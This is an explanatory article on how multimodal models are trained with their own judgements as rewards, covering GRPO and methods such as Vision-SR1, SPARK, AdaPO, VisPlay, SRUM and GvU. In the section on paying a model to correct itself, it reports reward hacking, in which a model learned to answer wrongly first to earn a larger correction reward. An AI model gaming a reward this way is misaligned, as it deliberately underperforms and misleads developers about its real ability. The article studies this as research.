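# Self-judgement as a reward in reinforcement learning for multimodal models

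## How a model comes to supply its own reward

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with images as well as text. A vision-language model writes answers to questions about pictures, an image generator turns a written prompt into a picture, and a unified multimodal model does both. These networks get most of their general ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of existing text and image data. Developers then usually train them further with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

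In self-judgement, the reward comes from the model itself. A developer prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is right, or measures how sure it was, and trains on the result. This is inexpensive, but it can reinforce the model's own mistakes. The model is called the policy, or generator, when it produces outputs, and training changes how it does so. The verifier, or judge, is whatever scores those outputs.

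### Answer keys and learned judges

The simplest reward compares the model's answer with a stored one. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models this way, with a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the answer key and 0 if it isn't. One of its test examples shows several ladybirds and asks how many dots they have altogether. A line of code can check the answer, 19, but somebody has to supply it first. For their own training questions, Wang and colleagues had several annotators solve each question independently and kept it only if they all arrived at the same number.

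Many tasks have no answer key, so developers use a learned judge, a neural network that scores outputs. It may be a reward model trained on human preferences, or an existing language model prompted to answer yes or no. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes this as a way of reusing human judgement, since people express their standards once and the judge applies them to as many outputs as training produces. However, a learned judge makes errors, and training will push the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

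### Turning rewards into training

Most of the recent work on self-reward uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of output *i*, which sets how hard the training pushes on it and in which direction, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

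Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model answers the ladybird question four times and gives 19, 22, 22 and 21. The answer in the key is 19, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The update then makes every token of the first answer somewhat more probable and every token of the other three somewhat less probable. Further terms in the objective limit how far the policy can move in one update.

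The exact figures depend on the divisor used to calculate the standard deviation, which papers often leave unstated. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the size of the group and the variety of rewards in it among the things that affect the estimate. Implementations also tend to add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when every output in a group scores the same.

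In that case every advantage is zero too, and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding the same bonus to every reward also leaves the advantages unchanged. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, what matters is how an output compares with others for the same prompt. Large groups are therefore useful, and *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 outputs per question. The formula works the same whether *r* came from an answer key, a panel of humans or the policy itself.

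### Verdicts, votes and confidence

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the self-rewards used for text-only models by the source of the signal, and this classification also applies to multimodal models.

The most literal way for a model to supply its own reward is to give an explicit verdict on its output. The developer shows the model its output with a judging prompt and turns the response into a number. In a text-only experiment, *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks each instruction into a checklist, has the model answer yes or no on every item, and uses the share of yeses as the reward. Suppose the instruction is to describe a city in under 100 words, name its main river and avoid exclamation marks. A response that meets two of these three requirements gets a reward of 2/3. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*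 (Chen and Pan, 2026) passes a generated image back through the part of the network that interprets images and uses the raw score it assigns to "Yes" as the next word. The model doesn't have to write an answer. Because this score is continuous, two images that would both pass can still receive different rewards.

Rewarding agreement among samples requires no judging prompt. The developer samples many answers to one question, treats the most common answer as correct (a pseudo-label), and gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it. A softer version gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the samples. In the ladybird example, voting would select 22, which is wrong, and reward both samples that gave it. The softer version would give 0.5 to each 22 and 0.25 to the 19 and to the 21. Yang and colleagues credit MM-UPT with bringing voting to multimodal reasoning. Voting requires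 answers that can match, so it suits counts and multiple-choice questions much better than long captions or generated pictures.

A model can also be rewarded for its confidence, meaning the likelihood it assigns to its own answer. A language model gives each token it writes a probability, and the reward is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. With probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.12 and the log-probability about −2.12, so the first answer earns more. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a text-only theoretical paper, uses this reward and classifies it as "LLM-as-a-Judge", although the model never receives a judging prompt. The field often uses the term this loosely. Other versions reward low entropy, meaning that the model's predictions concentrate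 on few possible next tokens. Image generators have a counterpart, in which Chen and Pan add noise back to a finished image and reward the generator for how well it predicts the way to remove that noise. Yang and colleagues warn that a probable answer may be wrong.

### Which weights do the scoring

The definition also depends on which copy of the weights produces the score. Chen and Pan define this most clearly, because their experiments compare the options directly. Their generator has a large set of weights that stays fixed and a small added set, called an adapter, that training updates.

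A shared judge uses the trunk plus the current adapter, so each update to the generator also changes the judge. This happens even though Chen and Pan block the training signal from flowing through the reward calculation, because the judge uses the same weights that the generator's training updates. A frozen judge uses only the original trunk while the policy trains with its adapter, so the same image and prompt always get the same score. A separate model shares no weights with the policy. Chen and Pan use three such models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, which all estimate human preferences from the finished picture.

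A verdict can come from any of these arrangements. Votes and likelihoods usually come from the current policy, so they are shared by default, though Tan and colleagues mention variants that use an older copy. A developer can also take a middle course, freezing the judge for a while, then replacing it with a newer copy of the policy and freezing that.

### True and false acceptance

A verifier can reject good outputs or accept bad ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error it makes. In an invented example, a policy gives 100 answers, 60 of them right.

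| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 54 / 60, or 0.90. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 10 / 40, or 0.25. Tan and colleagues call the errors in the lower left over-reward and those in the upper right under-reward. A verifier that accepts every answer has a *t* of 1 but also an *f* of 1, so its verdicts carry no information. The gap between the two rates is therefore a better first guide than *t* alone.

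The two rates also don't measure how often the policy is right. On harder questions, where only 20 answers in 100 are right, the same verifier accepts 18 right answers and 20 wrong ones. More than half of the rewards now go to errors, though neither rate has changed.

Real verifiers can be much worse than the invented one. Dash and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model separate from their policy, judge whether text responses followed instructions that simple rules could also check. When it judged each response as a whole, *t* was 0.48 and *f* was 0.34 (they report 1 − *f*, the rejection rate for wrong responses, as 0.66). When it judged one requirement at a time, *t* rose to 0.87 and *f* fell to 0.28. GPT-OSS-120B, a model six times the size, had a *t* of 0.55 and an *f* of 0.29 on whole responses, so in this test the form of the question mattered more than the size of the judge.

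### From language models to images

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, gave the idea its usual name in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a paper on text-only models. They objected to the standard practice of training a reward model on human preferences and then freezing it, because a frozen reward model is limited by its human data and can't improve while the policy does. They proposed training one model to both generate responses and judge them, so that it could get better at both.

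"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instruction examples written by people and 1,630 examples of how to judge a response, kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings. In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt and gave each one three scores out of five, whose average became the reward. The best and worst responses formed a pair unless their scores tied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used these pairs to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other, without running a reward model during training. The resulting model wrote and scored the responses in the next round. The judge therefore changed only between rounds, and training used batches of pairs, whereas GRPO scores fresh samples throughout training.

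Yuan and colleagues called the seed training the first iteration and ran two self-rewarded iterations after it. Over the three iterations, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of paired responses rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. This improvement in judging made the paper exciting, but it was small compared with the earlier rise from 65.1% to 78.7%, which came from training on examples derived from human rankings before any self-reward took place. The average response also grew to more than twice its length, which may have inflated the win rates, since longer responses tend to be rated higher. The model hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), also text-only, later tried to address that weakness by having the model judge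 individual steps of a solution.

Four months after Yuan and colleagues' method appeared, *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applied it directly to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, as a baseline for its own method. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the baseline cut the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture from 48.8% to 24.0%, but the score on a benchmark of open-ended image questions fell from 63.4 to 61.2. Zhou and colleagues worried that a model that makes too little use of the picture when it answers may do the same when it judges. Their own reward therefore combined the likelihood the model assigned to a response with a relevance score from CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a text fits an image.

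Zhou and colleagues still trained on preference pairs with DPO. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained vision-language models on a self-reward with GRPO, and Chen and Pan (2026) did the same for unified image generators.

### Why laboratories want it

Models are made to supply their own reward mainly because labelled data is scarce. Tan and colleagues describe this scarcity as the bottleneck for training on checkable answers, and they point to private and industrial collections that have plenty of material but almost no annotation. The problem is worse for images because an annotator has to look at each one, and a question that needs several annotators to agree costs several times as much to label.

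A separate judge also costs money. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Twenty steps took about 10.5 hours with ordinary GRPO and about 13 hours when the model also computed a self-reward. That is an increase of nearly a quarter, although the paper elsewhere puts the overhead at 10–15%. Running a second model locally as the judge would have taken at least one GPU away from training. A commercial model would have had to score every sampled response at every step, which Li and colleagues expect would quickly run into rate limits and more than double the cost. Image generators work on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder must turn into pixels before a separate judge such as ImageReward can score it. Chen and Pan point out that a generator can judge its own output without this step.

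Sometimes a model supplies its own reward because there is no other source. Dash and colleagues note that self-verification remains possible when no stronger judge is available. A string comparison can check whether a numerical answer is 19 or 22, but no comparable check exists for whether a paragraph describes a street scene faithfully, or whether a generated cat is looking out of the window as the prompt required.

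## The case for self-judgement in visual question answering

Defenders of self-judgement argue that a model may be able to mark answers to a question it couldn't answer itself, because marking is often easier than answering. Suppose a vision-language model is asked for the total number of dots on several ladybirds. It writes its answer token by token, so if it miscounts the dots on one ladybird, the mistake carries into the total. When the same model acts as judge, it starts with a finished answer. It can check the count for each ladybird separately, or compare an answer of 19 with an answer of 22 and look for where they differ.

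### What a second look can add

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) makes this argument in detail, though for office work rather than images. Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 makes ten attempts at a task such as a financial report. The same model then checks them against the source files, without seeing a reference answer. The paper lists four advantages the model has when checking.

Comparing several attempts shows the verifier where they disagree. In one worked example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million because they used a draft report, and another gives 120 million from the final version. The verifier can investigate this discrepancy, which no single attempt would have revealed. It can also concentrate on one claim, whereas the generator had to produce a whole document. It can check that claim by opening a file or redoing a sum. The generator had the same tools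 but no particular reason to use them there. Finally, the verifier can draw on accumulated skills, which are written instructions about common mistakes, such as a reminder to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

Choosing among the ten attempts in this way raised the average score on five benchmarks by 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude. When the verifier also revised the attempt it chose, the gains grew to 6.2 and 6.4 points. When the same model just read all ten attempts and picked one, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.0 points. Narrow checks help more than rereading, and Dash and colleagues' text-only judge also did better when it checked one requirement at a time.

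A model judging its own answer to a question about an image can check the answer against the image. This check is less independent than recalculating a spreadsheet, where the result doesn't depend on who runs the formula. The model rereads the image with the same network that may have misread it the first time.

Selection also helps little when the attempts agree. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks, selection with Claude gained 6.1 points where the attempts disagreed and only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer. Yet 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that shared blind spots can persist, and they leave the use of these verdicts as a reward to future work. Their list explains why self-judgement might work in training, but evidence that it does must come from systems trained on it.

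### Answering from a description alone

A reward based on an answer key depends only on the final answer. A vision-language model can therefore describe a picture wrongly, reach the right answer through general knowledge or a lucky guess, and still have its whole response rewarded. Li and colleagues call this a language shortcut and designed Vision-SR1 to discourage it.

In Vision-SR1, the model answers each question twice. It first sees the image and the question, and writes a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and a short answer. The training code gives this answer a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The same model then receives the question and its own description, without the image, and answers again. If this second answer also matches the label, the description counts as sufficient and earns a visual reward of 1. Each reward also includes a small bonus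 for following the required format.

If the model described the picture in the ladybird question as "three ladybirds, with seven, six and six dots", it could work out the answer, 19, from the description alone. It couldn't do that from a description like "several red ladybirds on a leaf", even if its first answer had been 19.

Suppose the model writes four responses. The first two answer 19, but only the first has a description that supports it. The other two fail on both passes. Leaving out the format bonus, the answer rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. These don't distinguish the supported answer from the lucky one. The visual rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. Li and colleagues keep the two sets of advantages separate and give each a weight of 0.5 in the training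 objective. They argue that adding the rewards first would hide which pass each reward came from.

It isn't entirely clear which words the visual reward trains. Li and colleagues describe it as feedback on the description, but they define its tokens as those of the second pass, in which the model answers from text alone. On that definition, some of the benefit would come from practice at reasoning from text. This fits their results on text-only mathematics, where training the 7-billion-parameter model on labelled image questions lowered its score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 73.4 to 68.2, while Vision-SR1 lowered it only to 70.8.

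The model supplies the second reader, and the system checks that reader's answer against the labelled answer, so the model never gives a verdict on itself. A wrong answer therefore can't earn a reward just because the model would rate it highly. A poor description can still earn one if the second pass guesses correctly, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance on a four-choice question. The second reader is a shared judge, so it also changes during training. Li and colleagues call the policy "frozen", but they freeze it only while it produces the two passes.

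They trained three models for 200 steps on about 47,000 labelled questions from 24 existing datasets. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the answer reward alone. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Labelled answers only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
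| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the gain came from the labels. The 7B model gained 10.7 points, 9.2 with the answer reward alone and 1.5 with the visual reward. MiMo gained 3.5 points from the visual reward, more than from the labels. On two benchmarks, the 7B model leads the fair baseline by 0.9 and 0.4 points. Li and colleagues report larger leads in their discussion, but they compare it there with an older model trained only on mathematics.

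The additional reward helped more on some tests outside the main seven. On OmniSpatial, a spatial reasoning benchmark, the 7B model scored 31.1 with the answer reward alone and 44.2 with Vision-SR1. MiMo's lead on the same test was only 2.3 points.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the models took the shortcut. They counted the cases where a model answered correctly but a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, couldn't recover the answer from the description the first model had written. They report that the self-reward lowered this rate for both Qwen models, but their printed averages don't match the seven benchmark figures beside them. Averaging those figures gives a fall from 9.1% to 8.4% for the 3B model and no change, at 8.7%, for the 7B model. So the 7B model's answers improved, but there is little sign that it took fewer shortcuts.

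### Training the model to judge

Vision-SR1 uses the model as a checker without training it to judge, but *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) adds that training. It keeps the sampled answers, which ordinary reinforcement learning discards after each update, and turns them into judging exercises. The training code has already marked each answer right or wrong, so the exercises need no extra labels. In them, the model decides whether a single answer is correct, picks the better of two answers, or corrects a wrong one.

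The same weights learn to answer, judge and revise. Given a new question, the trained model answers and judges its answer. If it rejects the answer, it tries again until it accepts one.

Liu and colleagues report that their 7B model scored higher than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by an average of 9.7 percentage points on seven reasoning benchmarks and 12.1 points on two reward benchmarks, which test how well a model judges responses. Their ablations separate the effect of the judging exercises from that of ordinary training on labelled answers.

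| Training | Reasoning | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Answering and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Full SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

The full method scored 3.6 points higher in reasoning and 4.1 points higher in judging than training on answers alone. The judging average counts each benchmark's mathematics subset twice, and one of these subsets rose by 29.6 points. Most of that rise had already appeared with training on answers alone.

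Training on judging alone (the "judging only" row) improved reasoning by 4.6 points, about three-quarters of the gain from training on answers. The text-only paper *Learning to Self-Verify* likewise found that training a model to check itself also improves its answers. This may be because checking a solution uses much of the same knowledge as writing one. But the effect isn't dependable. When Liu and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the judging exercises alone, its reasoning score rose by just 0.4 points and its judging score fell from 45.3 to 42.0.

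SPARK also shows that an untrained model can judge badly. When the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged and revised its own answers, its reasoning average fell from 49.1 to 39.9, and its score on the WeMath benchmark fell from 62.1 to 24.1. After the model was trained on labelled answers, the same procedure raised its average from 55.2 to 56.6. SPARK's average of 58.8 also includes self-checking, so its lead over the model trained on labelled answers is 2.2 points when both check themselves.

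In SPARK as Liu and colleagues define it, a simple rule always scores the model's answers against the labels, and the model's own verdicts are never used as the reward for those answers. Better judging can therefore improve the answers during training only through the shared weights, although the paper describes a loop in which better judging produces better training signals, which then produce better answers. This makes SPARK good evidence that a model can learn to judge itself, but not that its verdicts would be safe to train on. They may not be, since models may accept their own errors more readily than those of other models.

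At 32 billion parameters, SPARK raised the reasoning average from 57.2 to 65.0 and the judging average from 58.0 to 61.0. Liu and colleagues estimate that using a separate reward model would take about twice as much GPU capacity.

### Paying a model to correct itself

Teaching a model to correct itself requires deciding how much to reward a correction. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues show how easily this decision can go wrong. Their model answers a question about an image, then receives a prompt that warns of a possible error and asks for a final answer. Labelled answers determine whether each response is right.

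Without training, the warning made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers worse overall. After the model reconsidered them, its score fell from 68.2% to 60.0% on the MathVista benchmark and from 62.1% to 57.8% on WeMath. Liu and colleagues found a much larger drop on WeMath with the same model, but their test used a different procedure and could run for several rounds.

Wang and colleagues then tried two fixed rewards with GRPO. One gave more for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers. The accuracy of first answers collapsed because the model learned to give a wrong answer first and then correct it for the larger reward. The other gave more for two right answers. First answers stayed accurate, but final answers were hardly any better, so the model had learned little about evaluating itself.

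This is reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the developers wanted. It happened even though labels decided what was correct, so accurate verdicts aren't enough to prevent it. Rewarding improvement also creates an incentive to start badly.

Their remedy, AdaPO, adjusts the reward for each question according to how often the model's first answers to it are wrong. Correcting a mistake earns more than keeping a right answer when this error rate is above a chosen threshold, and less when it is below. For example, if the threshold is 0.6, the error rate is 0.5 and the scaling factors have a size of 1, a response that is right both times earns 1.1 and one that corrects a wrong first answer earns 0.9.

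AdaPO also adjusts the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. When the reward for correction is higher, it raises the penalty on first answers to discourage drift towards wrong ones. When the reward for keeping a right answer is higher, it raises the penalty on second answers to discourage the model from simply repeating itself.

Wang and colleagues report that AdaPO beat every baseline on 93.75% of tasks across eight benchmarks, and that self-evaluation improved by up to 25.5% in relative terms. They also tested SCoRe, an earlier method that trains in two stages to avoid the same exploit. SCoRe taught self-evaluation, but it left the model's first answers less accurate than ordinary GRPO did.

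Labels can also enter through another model. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images using web searches. One question is how long the bird in a photograph incubates its eggs. The model has to recognise the bird, search for the incubation period and mark each search result as useful or useless.

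Sathish and colleagues call this marking self-verification. During training, however, GPT-5 marks the same results after being given the true answer, and the model is rewarded for how closely its marks agree with GPT-5's, but only when its final answer is correct. After training, the model verifies its own evidence by filtering search results without GPT-5, though it learned to do this from GPT-5's marks.

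### Training without labelled answers

*VisPlay*, by He, Huang and colleagues, makes a much stronger claim, since it trains on images without any labelled questions or answers. It starts a questioner and a reasoner from the same base model and trains them in turn.

The questioner looks at an image and writes a group of questions. The reasoner, whose weights stay fixed during this stage, answers each question several times. If *c* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the questioner's basic reward is:

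r = 1 − |2c − 1|

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. If five out of ten answers are 22, the reward is 1, and if nine out of ten are 22, it is 0.2. This pushes the questioner towards questions that are difficult for the reasoner. A deduction for near-duplicates discourages repetition, and a badly formatted question gets no reward.

The reasoner trains next, while the questioner stays fixed. He and colleagues keep the questions for which *c* lies between 0.25 and 0.75, to avoid those already too easy to teach anything. They reward the reasoner for matching the majority answer, which serves as the pseudo-label, even when that answer is wrong. The filter makes wrong pseudo-labels more likely, because it removes the questions on which the reasoner's answers agree most, and these probably have the most reliable pseudo-labels.

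He and colleagues used another model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on questions about 200 images. The estimate was 72% for the first round of questions, 65% for the second and 61% for the third. Even so, the reasoner's accuracy rose from 39% before training to 49% after three rounds on the first set, and from 36% to 45% on the third and hardest set. This is the best evidence here for learning without labels, because the model improved even though, by that estimate, more than a quarter of its training answers were wrong. Majority voting can collapse, however. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no definitive way to verify the self-generated data or prevent errors from accumulating.

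The benchmark results are harder to trust. The paper's printed averages rise from 30.6 to 47.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.4 to 48.6 for the 7B version and from 43.6 to 45.7 for MiMo-VL-7B, but several of them don't match the seven scores they summarise. Recalculating from those scores gives a rise from 30.2 to 48.8 for the 3B model and from 40.4 to 49.9 for the 7B model, but a fall from 52.4 to 51.3 for MiMo. Progress was also uneven, with the 7B model's average dropping to 41.0 after the second round, almost back to where it started.

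Much of the 3B model's improvement came on HallusionBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 32.8 to 90.5. The starting score is worse than guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form rather than from interpreting images better.

He and colleagues also claim that VisPlay is competitive with training on human-labelled data. They report averages of 47.3 for VisPlay and 47.1 for labelled training with the 3B model, and 48.6 and 50.7 with the 7B model. But the labelled scores are identical to those Li and colleagues report for their own baseline, and two of them appear under different benchmark names. Without these two and HallusionBench, four comparable scores remain. On these, the 3B model did about as well with VisPlay as with labelled training (averaging about 44 and 43), but the 7B model did clearly worse with VisPlay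 (about 43 and 49).

### Where the reward comes from

Of the systems covered here that train on image questions, only VisPlay learns without labelled answers. The others, including some that their developers describe as self-rewarding or self-verifying, get much or all of their reward from outside the model. Their successes are evidence for combining self-judgement with labels, but much weaker evidence for replacing labels.

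| System | What comes from the model | What comes from labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1, Li and colleagues | A second answer, based only on its own description | The score for both answers |
| SPARK, Liu and colleagues | No reward; its verdicts guide revision after training | The score for its answers and the correct verdicts for the judging exercises |
| AdaPO, Wang and colleagues | No verdict used as a reward; it supplies a first answer and a revised one | The score for both answers and the error rate that adjusts the reward |
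| Search-result marking, Sathish and colleagues | Marks for search results, which the reward evaluates | The score for the final answer, and the true answer that GPT-5 sees when it marks the results |
| VisPlay, He and colleagues | The questions, the pseudo-labels and the agreement that sets the questioner's reward | Nothing |

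## The case for self-judgement in image generation

Most systems that learn to answer questions about pictures still rely on stored answers, but a prompt for an image has no single correct output to store. Many different images would satisfy "two red cups left of a plate", so training needs a way to judge how well each new image fits the prompt. Developers can use a separate reward model for this, or the generator itself if it can also interpret images.

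A unified multimodal model both generates and interprets images. Researchers call the parts responsible the generation branch and the understanding branch, and how much the two share depends on the design. Janus-Pro produces an image as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words. X-Omni does the same, then passes the tokens to a diffusion component that draws the finished picture. BAGEL has a separate set of weights for each job, and the two sets exchange information through shared attention. In every design, the generation branch goes from text to image and the understanding branch does the reverse.

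### Why one branch might teach the other

Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, observe that a unified model can often tell that a picture doesn't match a complicated prompt, yet can't draw one that does. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, attribute this to training, which tends to prioritise understanding and give generation less supervision. If the understanding branch can detect errors that the generation branch still makes, the generation branch could learn from the understanding branch's scores.

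Pan and colleagues tested this by applying their method to two versions of X-Omni. The weaker generator had slightly better understanding (50.69 against 49.76 on MMT-Bench) but scored only 0.21 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. The regular version scored 0.68. Training raised the weaker model's GenEval score by 138% and the regular model's by 19%. The absolute gains differed less, at about 0.29 and 0.13, and the weaker model finished at about 0.50, below where the regular one had started. The weaker generator still gained more, as the imbalance argument predicts, although a weak generator has more room to improve under any reward.

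A large outside model may understand images even better, so the imbalance doesn't explain why a model should be its own judge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Read It Back* that a unified model's understanding branch is well matched to the images its own generator produces, because the two branches share a tokenizer (which splits text into units), a vision encoder and pretraining data. They call this reward-policy alignment. The understanding branch only needs to be good at ranking this generator's images against each other, even if another model is a better judge of images in general.

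### SRUM: scoring images region by region

SRUM scores a batch of images once and then trains on the stored scores. The model first generates images for the training prompts of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects, attributes and relations. For BAGEL, an outside segmentation model proposes boxes around the objects. The understanding branch names what each box contains and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance to the prompt and visual quality. With a second judging prompt, it gives the layout of the whole image one score, which Jin and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. Scoring 6,000 images takes less than four GPU-hours.

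The understanding branch stays frozen while it scores images, and the cached scores don't change during training. Chen and Pan note that this avoids the feedback loop of a shared judge. But Jin and colleagues don't test whether the frozen judge would stay accurate as the generator changed, which would matter if a developer repeated the procedure on images from the trained model.

The scores then act as weights in the generator's ordinary training loss. Training mixes random noise ε into a compressed version of the image, x₀, and the network predicts a velocity *v*, the direction from the image to the noise. With α for the layout score and R for the score of each region, the loss is:

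L = E[α · R · (v − (ε − x₀))²] + λ · E[(v − (ε − x₀))²]

Where R is positive, lowering the loss improves the prediction of that region, so the generator becomes more likely to draw it. Where R is negative, the first term makes the generator less likely to draw the region. The second term keeps the generator close to the images it already makes, and λ = 0.5 worked best. Both terms contain the same squared error, so if they average it in the same way, a region's total weight is αR + 0.5. Training then pushes the generator away from a region only when αR falls below −0.5, so a region with a slightly negative R is still reinforced, but less than one with a positive R.

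SRUM raised BAGEL's overall score on T2I-CompBench from 82.18 to 86.55, or from 84.46 to 88.37 when BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing. The rise from 82.18 to 88.37 reported in the paper's abstract therefore includes the benefit of reasoning as well as that of SRUM. BLIP3o, the other model tested, gained only about one point.

Just over half of SRUM's gain on T2I-ReasonBench, a test of prompts that require reasoning, came from training BAGEL on its own images rather than from the self-judgement scores. When Jin and colleagues trained BAGEL on the same self-generated images without any weighting, its result rose from 43.82 to 45.37. SRUM raised it to 46.75.

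### GvU and Self-SpectraReward: reading the prompt back

Pan and colleagues' method, GvU, doesn't ask for a verdict. It gives the model its own picture and measures how probable the original prompt is as a text about that picture. The training code feeds in the words of the prompt one at a time and records the probability the model assigns to each before it appears. For an image *I* and a prompt with *L* tokens, the reward is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

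P(T | I) = (∏ⱼ p(Tⱼ | I, T₁ … Tⱼ₋₁))^(1/L)

Huang and colleagues' reward, SpectraReward, is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens given the image *y*:

R(x, y) = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, y)

The second formula is the logarithm of the first except in how it treats the first token, so the two rewards rank images almost identically. In the Self-SpectraReward version, a unified model's own understanding branch supplies the probabilities.

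Some words, such as the "of" in "left of", are easy to predict whatever the picture shows. They inflate the reward equally for every image made from the same prompt, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, the effect cancels out within the group. It cancels out for GvU too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any common factor.

GvU trains X-Omni with GRPO on 50,000 text prompts and no images. Its equations use the same parameters for the policy and the reward, which makes this a shared judge. Without a separate model to rewrite the prompts, X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, it rose from 84.08 to 85.68. On GenEval++, a harder set with three or more objects per prompt, it rose from 0.282 to 0.404. These scores climbed fairly steadily over 12,000 training steps. The results show that the self-reward works,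 but Pan and colleagues don't train X-Omni with an outside reward model, so we can't tell whether the self-reward works better than one.

They also tried to show that the reward responds to detail by deleting the words for number, colour or position from the prompt and scoring the same images again. The reward fell each time. But this test changes only the text, so part of the fall could come from the shortened prompt being less natural English.

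Huang and colleagues scored different images against the same prompt, which asked for two cats. When the image showed five cats instead, the probability of "Two" fell, while the probabilities of the other words hardly changed. This is much better evidence, but it comes from four pairs of images, and it is easier to tell five cats from two than three from two.

Self-SpectraReward raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 84.0 to 89.5. On TIIF-Bench, which tests instruction following, it raised BAGEL's score from 75.2 to 85.1 on short prompts and from 78.6 to 84.3 on long ones. The paper isn't clear about whether the judge changes during training. It describes the reward model as frozen in the general method, but for the self-judging version it uses the same parameter symbol for both branches and mentions optimising only the generation branch.

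### Three cups instead of two

Suppose that BAGEL receives the prompt "two red cups left of a plate" and draws three red cups to the left of a plate.

SRUM might well miss the mistake. Each of the three boxes contains a relevant, well-drawn red cup, which could score 0.95. The layout is also right, since the judging prompt covers the arrangement of objects and the cups are on the correct side. If α is also 0.95, each cup gets a total weight of about 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.5, or 1.40, and training reinforces all three. An example from Jin and colleagues suggests that this could happen. For "a microwave hidden by a horse", the judge gave 0.95 to several overlapping boxes that it described in identical words as a brown horse, so one object can receive a high score more than once.

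However, the judge is given the whole prompt and could mark down one cup as superfluous. A score of −0.7 would give that cup a weight of about −0.17, which would push the model slightly away from generating it. On GenEval's counting prompts, BAGEL scored 0.81 before training, 0.79 after training on its own images without scores, and 0.83 with SRUM, so the scores must reflect some errors of this kind.

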